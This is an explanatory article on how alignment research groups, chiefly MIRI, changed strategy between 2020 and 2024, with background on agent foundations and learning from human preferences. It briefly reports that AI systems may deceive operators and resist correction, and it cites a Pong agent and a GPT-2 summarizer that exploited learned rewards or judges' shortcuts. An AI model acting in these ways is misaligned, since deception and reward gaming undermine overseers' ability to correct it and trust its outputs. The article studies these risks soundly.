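# How alignment research organizations changed strategy after GPT-3 and GPT-4

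## Alignment groups before GPT-3, and the models that followed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. In early 2020, a handful of nonprofits, university centres and company teams did most of this work, and the largest nonprofit had about twenty researchers. Over the next six years, many of these organizations changed what they do. Some gave up theoretical research for public communication and policy, and new nonprofits formed to run experiments on language models. Much of the research also moved into frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during the same period and may have contributed to these changes.

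Developers usually choose a score and use a training procedure to search for behaviour that earns a high one, rather than writing out the behaviour they want. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, called the resulting trouble the specification problem, because the usual method assumes a perfect description of the right behaviour in every situation, and nobody has one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Its score has to come from its own sensors, and a simple score will often reward something other than a clean table.

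Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They argued that a superintelligent system would by default have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction, because more resources help with nearly any goal. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

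### Theory and experiment

Around 2020, researchers approached alignment in two main ways. One was agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on how idealized reasoning agents work, meant as groundwork for alignment. The name comes from MIRI, which renamed its research agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from another agenda it planned to pursue in parallel, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

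In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a ball drops into a box containing a complicated contraption of levers and ramps, then comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle doubt about which contraption is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the contraption also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may know every lever and still be unable to work out the answer in time. Soares and Fallenstein called this kind of doubt logical uncertainty, and an AI system faces it whenever it predicts what a plan or a piece of software will do.

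Two years later, MIRI's *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language, including unproved ones, and improves those probabilities over time. The paper's test of good reasoning treats the probabilities as market prices. Very roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses should be able to earn unlimited profits by trading at those prices. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it describes what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty would look like.

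Soares and Fallenstein argued for beginning with theory because no designs for smarter-than-human systems existed, so most of the work of aligning one could not yet start. They also distrusted testing. They cited an experiment in which a search program, tasked with building an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have found that solution, and a smarter system could surprise its makers more badly. They took chess as their model. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of trees of possible moves. Nobody could run that ideal player, but it helped programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

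Empirical alignment research is alignment research done by experiment on existing machine-learning models. The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, is a good example. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a score by hand. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. From these choices a neural network learned to estimate a reward for each moment of behaviour. If the estimated rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the method takes the chance that the person prefers the first clip to be

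e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

a rule much like the one behind chess ratings, and it adjusts the estimates until they fit the person's choices. Meanwhile the network that controlled the robot practised earning as much estimated reward as it could. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

The experiments also produced failures. In one set of tests, a program stood in for the person and picked whichever clip had the higher true score. When the researchers collected all these comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. It was already predictable that a learned reward could mislead an agent, but the tests showed when this happened and that collecting comparisons throughout training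 reduced it.

Two other kinds of experimental work come up often in the later history. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and developers often run them before release.

Researchers were already experimenting on language models by then. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the backflip method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained the model to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The judges preferred these copies to reference summaries written by humans, perhaps because some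 judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. This was a small, harmless case, eight months before GPT-3, of a language model that may have learned to exploit its judges' shortcut instead of doing what they wanted.

### The groups at the start of 2020

Six groups account for most of the early part of the story.

| Group | Approach | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000 | Mathematical and conceptual research, including agent foundations; much of it unpublished | 20 researchers by February 2020; about $6 million spent in 2019 |
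| Safety teams at OpenAI, San Francisco | Training models from human feedback; interpretability | 7 people in the main alignment team at the end of 2020 |
| Safety team at DeepMind, a London company owned by Google | Theory of how agents respond to rewards, and experiments on learning systems | One team in a much larger laboratory |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016 | Learning what people want from what they do | About $2 million spent in 2019 |
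| Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, founded in 2018 | Splitting hard questions into parts that are easy to check | About $1 million spent in 2019 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford University, founded in 2005 | Philosophy, strategy and some theory of how machines could learn values | Alignment was one subject among several |

The group sizes are not strictly comparable. The figure of seven for OpenAI comes from a later forum post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which excludes interpretability researchers. A small team in a company could also use computing power and unreleased models that no nonprofit had.

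Both nonprofits and companies employed theorists and experimenters. Ought, a nonprofit, ran experiments, at first with people answering the small questions and then with GPT-2 in their place. DeepMind's team published theory. MIRI's work was the most mathematical, and the organization was growing. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) reported eight more research staff than two years before, projected a budget of $6.8 million for 2020 and expected to add around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. It conceded that progress had been slower than expected, but still planned to do more of the same research with more people.

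### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The network has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training on a huge amount of text, gradient descent gradually adjusts them to make the actual next token more likely. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

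OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Until then, a language model usually needed further training on thousands of examples of a task to do it well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3 could often get by with a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

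GPT-3's size made a large difference in arithmetic. Given some worked examples, it got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so memorization explains little of the result. In another test, people trying to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-3 could almost never spell a word backwards, even when given a hundred examples.

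Participants in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It offered a simple chat window to a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had been further trained on human preferences, using a descendant of the backflip method. It reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, and its effect on public awareness was probably larger than the technical advance. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. The model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, but about 17 percentage points below human test-takers.

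GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a full simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from GPT-3.5's 70.0%. A reanalysis by Martinez, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes, put GPT-4's bar result lower, at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys.

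Three other details in the report matter for what alignment groups did next. First, GPT-4's exam scores came mainly from training on next-token prediction, and the human-feedback stage hardly affected them. Second, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the prediction error and C is the computing power used in training. Third, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could use GPT-4 but could not examine how it worked inside.

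As of late 2026, the successors to these models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics.

### Assumptions under pressure

The models bore on three assumptions about future AI, one of which was how soon it would come. Soares and Fallenstein answered the objection that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away by arguing that the groundwork would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. That holds only if the groundwork is finished before they arrive. MIRI (2024) wrote in a newsletter that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Some of them found it more plausible than before that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) with few or no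 further advances in algorithms.

Exam scores are weak evidence about AI timelines. GPT-4 still made up facts, ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and solved 3 of 45 hard coding exercises. The regular improvement with scale was better evidence for short timelines than any single score. But OpenAI could forecast only the error in predicting text and the success rate on some simple programming problems, and it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

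Another assumption was about how advanced AI would be built. Agent foundations research aimed at problems that almost any advanced AI system would face, so in principle it did not depend on the method. Some other work did. According to MIRI (2020), its main programme from 2017 was a search for a basis for AI other than gradient descent. After GPT-3, a neural network trained on text looked like a serious candidate for the starting point of general AI, and any replacement for gradient descent would have had to catch up with it. One could still hold that a text predictor lacks the goals that make an advanced agent dangerous, and that such an agent would come from somewhere else.

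The last assumption was that researchers could learn little about future systems from existing ones. GPT-3 and its successors were not smarter than people, but they followed instructions in ordinary language and did many tasks nobody had specifically trained them to do. Researchers could now try to measure whether a model misleads its user. The makeshift radio objection applies to tests on GPT-4 as much as it did to tests on any system in 2014, and people who agreed about what the models could do still disagreed about how much researchers could learn from such tests about far more capable systems.

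The main organizational changes came in this order:

- **December 2020:** MIRI announces a move away from its 2017 research programme.
- **December 2020:** OpenAI (2020) announces the departure of Dario Amodei, who co-founds Anthropic the next year.
- **2021:** Two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, start work.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI sets up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.
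- **2023:** Apollo Research starts work, and METR separates from the Alignment Research Center; both are nonprofits that run evaluations.
- **April 2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- **May 2024:** MIRI reports new hires for public communication and for technical governance, which is technical research that serves policy.
- **May 2024:** Sutskever and Leike resign from OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reported.
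- **May 2024:** OpenAI forms a new safety committee weeks after dismantling its safety team, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

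## What counts as a change of mind by an organization

Outsiders can easily date an organization's change of strategy, but it is harder for them to tell whether anyone there changed their mind. They usually learn about the beliefs behind a change from an announcement, and the people who write announcements also have to consider donors, staff and the organization's reputation.

A pivot is a change in an organization's main activity or method, as opposed to growth or a new project alongside the old ones. An update is a change in its beliefs caused by evidence. An organization states an update when it names the old view, the evidence and the new view.

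Management scholars use "pivot" less strictly. *Pivoting in Business and Entrepreneurship*, a review of 66 articles, found no agreed definition, with meanings ranging from a minor product change to a new identity for the whole firm. Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal (2024), in *The Theory-Based View and Strategic Pivots*, define a pivot as a change of strategy based on revised beliefs. That definition suits a study of how entrepreneurs learn, but calling a change of course a pivot then assumes that it came from learning.

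An organization can change course without changing its view of its own work. *Rethinking the Pivot*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes a company called Contraline that had a gel for blocking the flow of sperm. The company first offered the gel as an alternative to neutering pets, but its founders learned that vets had little reason to want it because neutering was quick and profitable. Three months after launching, the company kept the gel but turned to contraception for men.

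So one has to ask which belief changed. Someone could still agree with Soares and Fallenstein about which problems matter, for example, but no longer believe there is time to solve them. An organization can also change strategy without anyone changing their mind. A grant may run out, or the founders may hand over to people who always thought differently, which changes the official view but no individual's view.

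Leaders may also lose some confidence in a method but keep using it, because they still think it is the best one they have or because they would lose too much by switching. Using millions of papers and patents, Stein, Wang and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades. The study is about researchers and inventors, not organizations, and people who move a long way may differ in other respects from people who stay. Still, a team of mathematicians who have come to doubt their approach has a reason to continue with it, since their work in a new area may have less impact.

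### Five kinds of reason

Most explanations for a pivot by an alignment group fall under one or more of five headings. The examples here are invented.

| Reason | What the leaders think | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Our work may be sound, but advanced AI will arrive before we finish it | An institute whose theory needs another twenty years comes to expect advanced AI within ten |
| Progress | Our work went worse than we expected | After four years, a team has solved none of the problems it meant to solve in two |
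| Relevance | Language models show that we should study different systems or questions | A group that studied game-playing agents switches to chatbots, because it now expects general AI to grow out of them |
| Opportunity | Something else, such as policy, has become more likely to succeed | Legislators who used to ignore a group start asking for its advice, and it moves most of its staff to policy |
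| Resource | Money, staff, computing power or access to models leaves us little choice, or offers us a better one | A nonprofit loses its largest donor and accepts a grant for a different kind of work |

Resources are the only reason for changing strategy that requires no change of belief about AI, the research or the alternatives. *Pivoting in Business and Entrepreneurship* makes a related distinction between opportunity pivots and survival pivots. According to the review, opportunity pivots tend to be gradual and to happen in profitable firms with resources to spare, while survival pivots are fast and sweeping and happen in firms that have yet to make a profit. A sudden and complete change of programme is therefore some reason to look at an organization's accounts, though a sharp revision of its AI timelines could also cause such a change.

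When an organization says "We will not finish in time," it may mean that AI sped up, that its research went slowly, or both. The first explanation reflects better on the researchers, so organizations might give it more often than it is true.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how these reasons interact. Suppose that a research programme's chance of helping is the chance that it finishes in time, multiplied by the chance that it is useful if finished. At the start this is

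0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Policy work has a 0.01 chance of helping, so research looks ten times better. Then AI progress speeds up, and the chance of finishing in time falls to 0.15:

0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.

Meanwhile the public becomes more receptive, policy rises to 0.05, and the ranking reverses. But the group's estimate of how good its theory is is still 0.2.

With these numbers, neither change alone would have been enough for a pivot. Research would still lead 0.03 to 0.01 if only the timelines had shortened, and 0.10 to 0.05 if only the public had become more receptive. A group in this position that explained its pivot entirely by short timelines would be leaving out a necessary cause, the public's greater receptiveness.

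Now suppose that timelines stay the same but the researchers come to doubt the theory, so its chance of being useful falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Research again comes to 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, and the group still moves to policy. An outsider who sees only the pivot cannot tell which of the two changes caused it. In the model, a large update can also happen without a pivot. If the chance of being useful halves to 0.1 and nothing else changes, research comes to 0.05 and policy to 0.01, so the group should continue its research.

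The model is crude because it ignores costs, the value of a half-finished theory and the possibility that policy work does harm. It also compares whole programmes, whereas an organization deciding where to put its next researcher should ask what that one person would add. It leaves out resource reasons, since losing a grant changes what a group can afford but may not change any of the probabilities.

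### How firms decide to change

Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *What is a pivot?*, studied how such decisions came about at seven young companies developing energy and clean technology. None had a product on the market at the start. Kirtley visited every few months and interviewed several people at each firm about the decisions they were facing, so the study did not have to rely on founders' later memories. It covers 93 decisions in which at least one option would have changed the firm's strategy. The firms kept their strategy in 72 of them and changed it in 21.

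The firms changed strategy only after new information conflicted with their beliefs or expanded them. Kirtley gave examples in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine. Firms dropped something, such as a product, when information contradicted a belief, and added something when it expanded one. One team said its microchip technology would change the world until it found that it could build a product from off-the-shelf parts. The founders then began to talk about their "core technology" instead, and added a second product before finishing the first.

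The founders usually held firm under pressure. At one company, potential investors kept asking to see something that worked. The full-sized machine was as big as a room and cost a couple of million dollars. The founders refused to build a small version, which they thought would be a toy because their technology mattered only at full scale. It took them a couple more years to raise the money they needed, and Kirtley does not know whether they were right to refuse.

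A contradiction did not have to mean that the original idea was wrong. In another of Kirtley's examples, founders still believe that their product would work best as a component in other companies' systems, but those companies do not want to buy it, so the founders have to do something else. A research group that changes strategy because of timing is in a similar position.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that a pivot is a single decision. Only three of the seven firms pivoted, according to UVA Darden, and each did so through several decisions. One began as a product company for several industries and two years later was a service company for one part of the energy industry. That took 18 decisions, including some not to change, and for six months the firm lived on grants with no defined product. Kirtley heard the word "pivot" perhaps twice in a couple of hundred hours of interviews,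 from people looking back. Opportunities led to changes more often than problems did.

Seven firms in one industry are a small sample, and Kirtley could not say why some information changed the founders' beliefs and other information did not. The link between belief and strategy may also be partly circular, since founders who have half decided to change strategy may already be talking differently. The point that small decisions accumulate into a change of strategy seems more solid. If alignment groups are similar, a single dated announcement probably reflects many smaller decisions, and what the group wrote in the months before may be better evidence of its reasons than the announcement itself.

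### How firms explain a change to their backers

The compelling plan that wins a young company its first money and staff makes it harder for the company to do something else later. McDonald and Gao (2019), in *Pivoting Isn’t Enough?*, studied this problem by comparing ventures in a new area of financial technology. The ventures changed course in parallel and ended up with similar products, but handled their audiences very differently. Şen (2023), in *Managing Strategic Reorientation of New Ventures in a Developing Country Context*, summarizes the two cases under the pseudonyms Standard and Poors.

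| Period | Standard: product | Standard: stated purpose | Poors: product | Poors: stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Simulated investing by amateurs, whose strategies customers could copy | Democratizing finance | Dashboard of investment performance | Transparent investing information |
| 2010–2011 | Platform for professional money managers | Democratizing finance | Social network for investors | Making investing social |
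| From 2011 | Automated adviser | Democratizing finance | Automated adviser | Trusted retirement advice |

Standard's founders had learned that very few amateurs were good enough to qualify for the service, and that most of those who did were already active professionals. This contradicted the original plan, but the company presented each new product as another way to democratize finance. Standard succeeded, while Poors, which gave itself a new purpose each time, failed.

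McDonald and Gao propose that a venture can avoid a penalty if it starts with an aim abstract enough to leave room to manoeuvre, justifies each change as serving that aim, and prepares and consoles the people who lose by the change. They write that this may let entrepreneurs alter strategy "while portraying faithfulness to enduring aims". Two cases cannot establish that Standard's way of talking saved it, especially since Poors also earned too little money. But they show that a company can abandon a central assumption while its backers hear mainly about continuity.

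A BusinessDay article for managers, drawing on interviews with hundreds of founders, executives, analysts and journalists, explains why companies are tempted to do this. A change of direction is "an implicit admission" that the earlier plan was flawed, and can make the founders look incompetent. The article recommends "umbrella ambitions" over narrow solutions. Alignment groups have an umbrella ambition almost by definition. Proving theorems, testing chatbots and drafting legislation can all serve the aim of making advanced AI safe, so a group can truthfully say its mission is unchanged after nearly any pivot.

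### How far start-ups resemble research groups

Like a start-up, a donor-funded research group depends on backers who paid for a particular plan, and it has little past performance to judge itself by. The main example in the BusinessDay article is Roald Amundsen, who won a grant from the Norwegian Parliament and raised money from many other people for an expedition to the North Pole. When he heard that Robert Peary and Frederick Cook had got there first, he decided to go to the South Pole instead, and he told Norwegians that his mission had been scientific discovery from the beginning.

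Backers who feel close to a venture may be the hardest to tell about a change of strategy. *The Art of the Pivot*, a study by Christian Hampel and colleagues, examines how ventures manage these relationships. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's report on the study, users who have bonded with a company can treat an unwelcome change as a betrayal, and the danger grows in the later stages of a venture. Donors who gave because they believed in a theory might react the same way, though donors and users are not the same.

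The biggest difference is in the feedback. A start-up finds out within months or a few years whether customers will buy its product. Donors to an alignment group mostly pay for benefits to other people, and nobody can yet observe whether a theory would make some future system safe. Evidence that a plan is failing therefore arrives slowly and is easier to dispute, which suggests that research groups will stick to a failing plan longer than start-ups do. They may also find it easier to say so when they stop, because researchers often respect a colleague who admits an error, and some donors do too. It is unclear which effect is larger.

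### Four questions for an announcement

Four questions help to separate a stated update from a mere change of plan:

1. Does the organization name the view it held before?
2. Does it name the evidence that changed that view?
3. Does it say that the earlier view was wrong, or is now less likely?
4. Does it tie the new plan to that change of view?

If a group writes, "We are excited to expand our work into policy," the answer to all four questions is no. The answers would all be yes if it wrote, "In 2019 we expected to finish our theory before advanced AI arrived. After seeing GPT-4 we think that unlikely, so we are moving to policy, where a few years may be enough." The group would then have changed its mind about timing, though it would have said nothing against its theory.

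Most real statements fall somewhere in between. The makers of Glitch, an online game, shut it down in 2012 to turn their messaging tool into what became Slack. According to BusinessDay, they apologized publicly and said the game had failed to attract enough players. They thus gave evidence for the change and came close to admitting a mistake. Two of Glitch's original investors still helped fund Slack.

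The first question is easier to answer if an organization wrote down its assumptions in advance. Valentine and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 interviews with 261 entrepreneurs in a randomized trial in London, which trained some of them to spell out a theory of their business and test it. The researchers distinguished several kinds of pivot from 15 detailed case histories. Entrepreneurs who had both a written theory and formal tests could give a clear and coherent rationale for changing. Those with no clear theory reacted to outside events, changed course often and made changes that fit together poorly. Alignment groups that published research agendas have at least given outsiders something to compare later statements with.

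These questions can't prove whether a change of mind caused a pivot, because people may keep quiet about an update for legal or personal reasons, and an update they do state may not be the cause. *Pivoting in Action*, a long-term observational study of a young biotechnology company, found that chief executives can protect themselves from the failure of their own strategies by describing each change as a scientific revision. Leaders who call the old strategy a hypothesis can celebrate its failure as a lesson instead of having to defend themselves. Alignment researchers talk about hypotheses and evidence every day, so they can easily describe a pivot this way, but the order of events is harder to fake. If a group's main grant ended in March and its new beliefs first appeared in April, the loss of funding deserves a careful look as a possible reason for the pivot, however well the announcement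 answers the four questions.

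## MIRI's withdrawal from its own research, 2020–2024

MIRI stopped doing its main research in two steps. In December 2020 it turned away from an engineering programme that it had begun in 2017, but its agent foundations team kept working until MIRI parted with it in June 2024. MIRI gave different reasons for the two decisions. People often confuse them and wrongly conclude that MIRI declared its mathematics a failure in 2020.

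### The turn to mathematics in 2013

MIRI had changed direction before. According to MIRI's history, its founders created it to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about the risks from such AI.

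In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and made mathematics its priority. MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would do much good, and thought that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. It chose mathematics partly to help it recruit. A mathematician can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem, and may want to work on it without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. Before hiring anyone, MIRI planned to test the approach with small workshops costing about $5,000 each.

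The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein came out the next year. MIRI later scored its public research on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) gives these results:

| Area | Question | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose, for example when others can predict its choice? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Embedded world-models | How can a reasoner model a world that is bigger than itself and contains it? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
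| Robust delegation | How can an agent hand over to a more capable successor and still get what it wanted? | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had predicted only a 1 for robust delegation in 2017. MIRI scored its own work, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the theory would help align an AI system, but they do show that MIRI's leaders did not think agent foundations was stalling when they started something else.

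### The programme of 2017

Early in 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as part of the evidence. Within months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without any large new idea. The researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier. They still thought it quite likely to arrive later than that.

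MIRI also had more money than it had planned for. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. The extra money let it add a new line of research without dropping the old one.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the aim of the new work "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought that people were still confused in this way about words like "optimization" and "aiming", and that nobody could safely point a very powerful system at a task until that confusion was resolved.

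The new programme had three themes:

- finding new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would be transparent and easy to align from the start;
- working out which parts of thinking can be made very transparent;
- running experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had so far put into a computer environment.

Soares explained his worry about gradient descent with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected genomes for reproductive success, but it produced brains that pursue other things, such as ice cream and video games, and that invented birth control. Training that selects a network for high scores might likewise produce a system with its own goals. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, a very ambitious goal for a group of its size, though it was not trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed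 or cost. Soares conceded that most outsiders would see only academic interest in the work, and that its algorithms would not be used for tasks like classifying images anytime soon.

The programme also let MIRI employ good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations research required what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

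MIRI had written in 2017 that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine-learning systems. Yet that same year it cut back *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 agenda it had meant to pursue alongside agent foundations, because the problems looked less tractable. The researchers working on that agenda moved on to other projects. Soares argued that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making such systems robust. On that view, the most likely kind of AGI was also nearly hopeless to align, so it made sense to look for another kind. The plan could succeed only if MIRI found one in time and developers then used it.

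### Research behind closed doors

MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares used two comparisons to explain why it was hard to know in advance which results were safe to publish. Alignment theory might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds for every number in a calculation so that rounding errors cannot mislead anyone, but does nothing to speed up other people's computing. In that case, MIRI should publish everything. Or it might be like probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat in a picture by itself but helped researchers invent the methods that can. In that case, a deep theory of optimization might help people build dangerous systems sooner.

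Soares also thought that secrecy would make the research faster. Staff had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares expected substantial costs, including less feedback from outside scientists, more trouble recruiting, and donors who could not tell whether the work deserved support, but he still predicted a significant gain in speed on balance.

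He wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it might open a way to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems. Hiring was slower than planned at first. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI reported a net gain of two researchers towards a target of ten for 2018 and 2019.

### "Largely failed"

By December 2019, MIRI was describing its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's annual update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

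If the programme failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, another team might succeed with the same plan. If the problem was too hard, even a better team would need more time than anyone was likely to have. A flaw in the theory would cast the most doubt on the rest of MIRI's research, because Soares had described the programme in 2018 as closely continuous with agent foundations. He wrote that anyone who was not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by the new work either. In 2020 many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the projects.

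MIRI stopped partly because Soares thought its research was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how difficult alignment was. He reported the slow pace as news, but did not write that AGI had come to look any nearer during 2020. This reason was therefore mainly about progress, although the slow progress looked fatal only because AGI's arrival set a deadline.

MIRI's update and its plans suggest that GPT-3, released seven months before the update, was not the main cause of the retreat. The update did not mention GPT-3 or any other language model. MIRI's newsletter summarized the reason as "less concrete progress than we expected" and also left GPT-3 out, although its list of AI news included AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These omissions are weak evidence, since GPT-3 may well have contributed to Soares's sense of how near AGI was. But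 if MIRI's leaders had concluded that they should be studying language models, they would have had reason to move towards the experimental work that was growing elsewhere. Instead, they remained pessimistic about most other proposals in the field and expected that their next projects would not resemble whatever was popular outside MIRI.

The pandemic may have had more to do with the timing. Much of the staff left Berkeley in March 2020, and many researchers ended up living and working together in fairly rural places. They found that they tried things and dropped them faster. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest of the resulting changes of course. A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI described its funding as good and held no fundraiser that winter.

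MIRI had no replacement ready for the old programme. It might pursue several approaches at once, commit to an entirely new one after some exploration, or reuse ideas from the old programme in another form. Some of the people on the programme left, and others moved to new experiments.

### What MIRI did not give up in 2020

In the same update, MIRI reported new agent foundations research and named two pieces as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. Textbook models fix the boundary between an agent and its environment, with information passing in one direction and actions in the other. Garrabrant treated that boundary as one of several ways to divide up the same situation, which makes it possible to ask when one agent is part of another. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with reasoners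 whose hypotheses may not include the true one, as is usually the case for an agent smaller than the world around it.

Some readers still took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A staff member corrected them on a forum, saying that MIRI was scaling back the directions from 2017 but still pursuing agent foundations. The confusion was partly over terminology. One of the people who had made the claim explained that they had used "agent foundations" broadly, to mean any attempt to understand agency from the ground up, which included the 2017 programme. Critics have since cited the update as an admission that MIRI's theoretical work as a whole had failed, but Soares did not write that.

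### Two years of regrouping

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. During this time it supported the agent foundations team and what was left of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, although MIRI added in a footnote that the team stayed the same size and that nobody had tried to enlarge it. It also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other groups. According to MIRI (2024), its yearly spending fell from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022.

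MIRI put much of this effort into explaining its views to other researchers. In late 2021 and early 2022, it published long written conversations between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. A central question in the conversations with Christiano was whether AI would improve gradually, with plenty of warning, or in sudden jumps. The two struggled to find predictions they disagreed on that could be tested soon. In a later thread with MIRI's Rob Bensinger, a commenter complained that Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had gone almost nowhere. Yudkowsky and Christiano did eventually bet on when AI would manage a mathematics olympiad challenge, but the commenter thought this had little to do with their real dispute.

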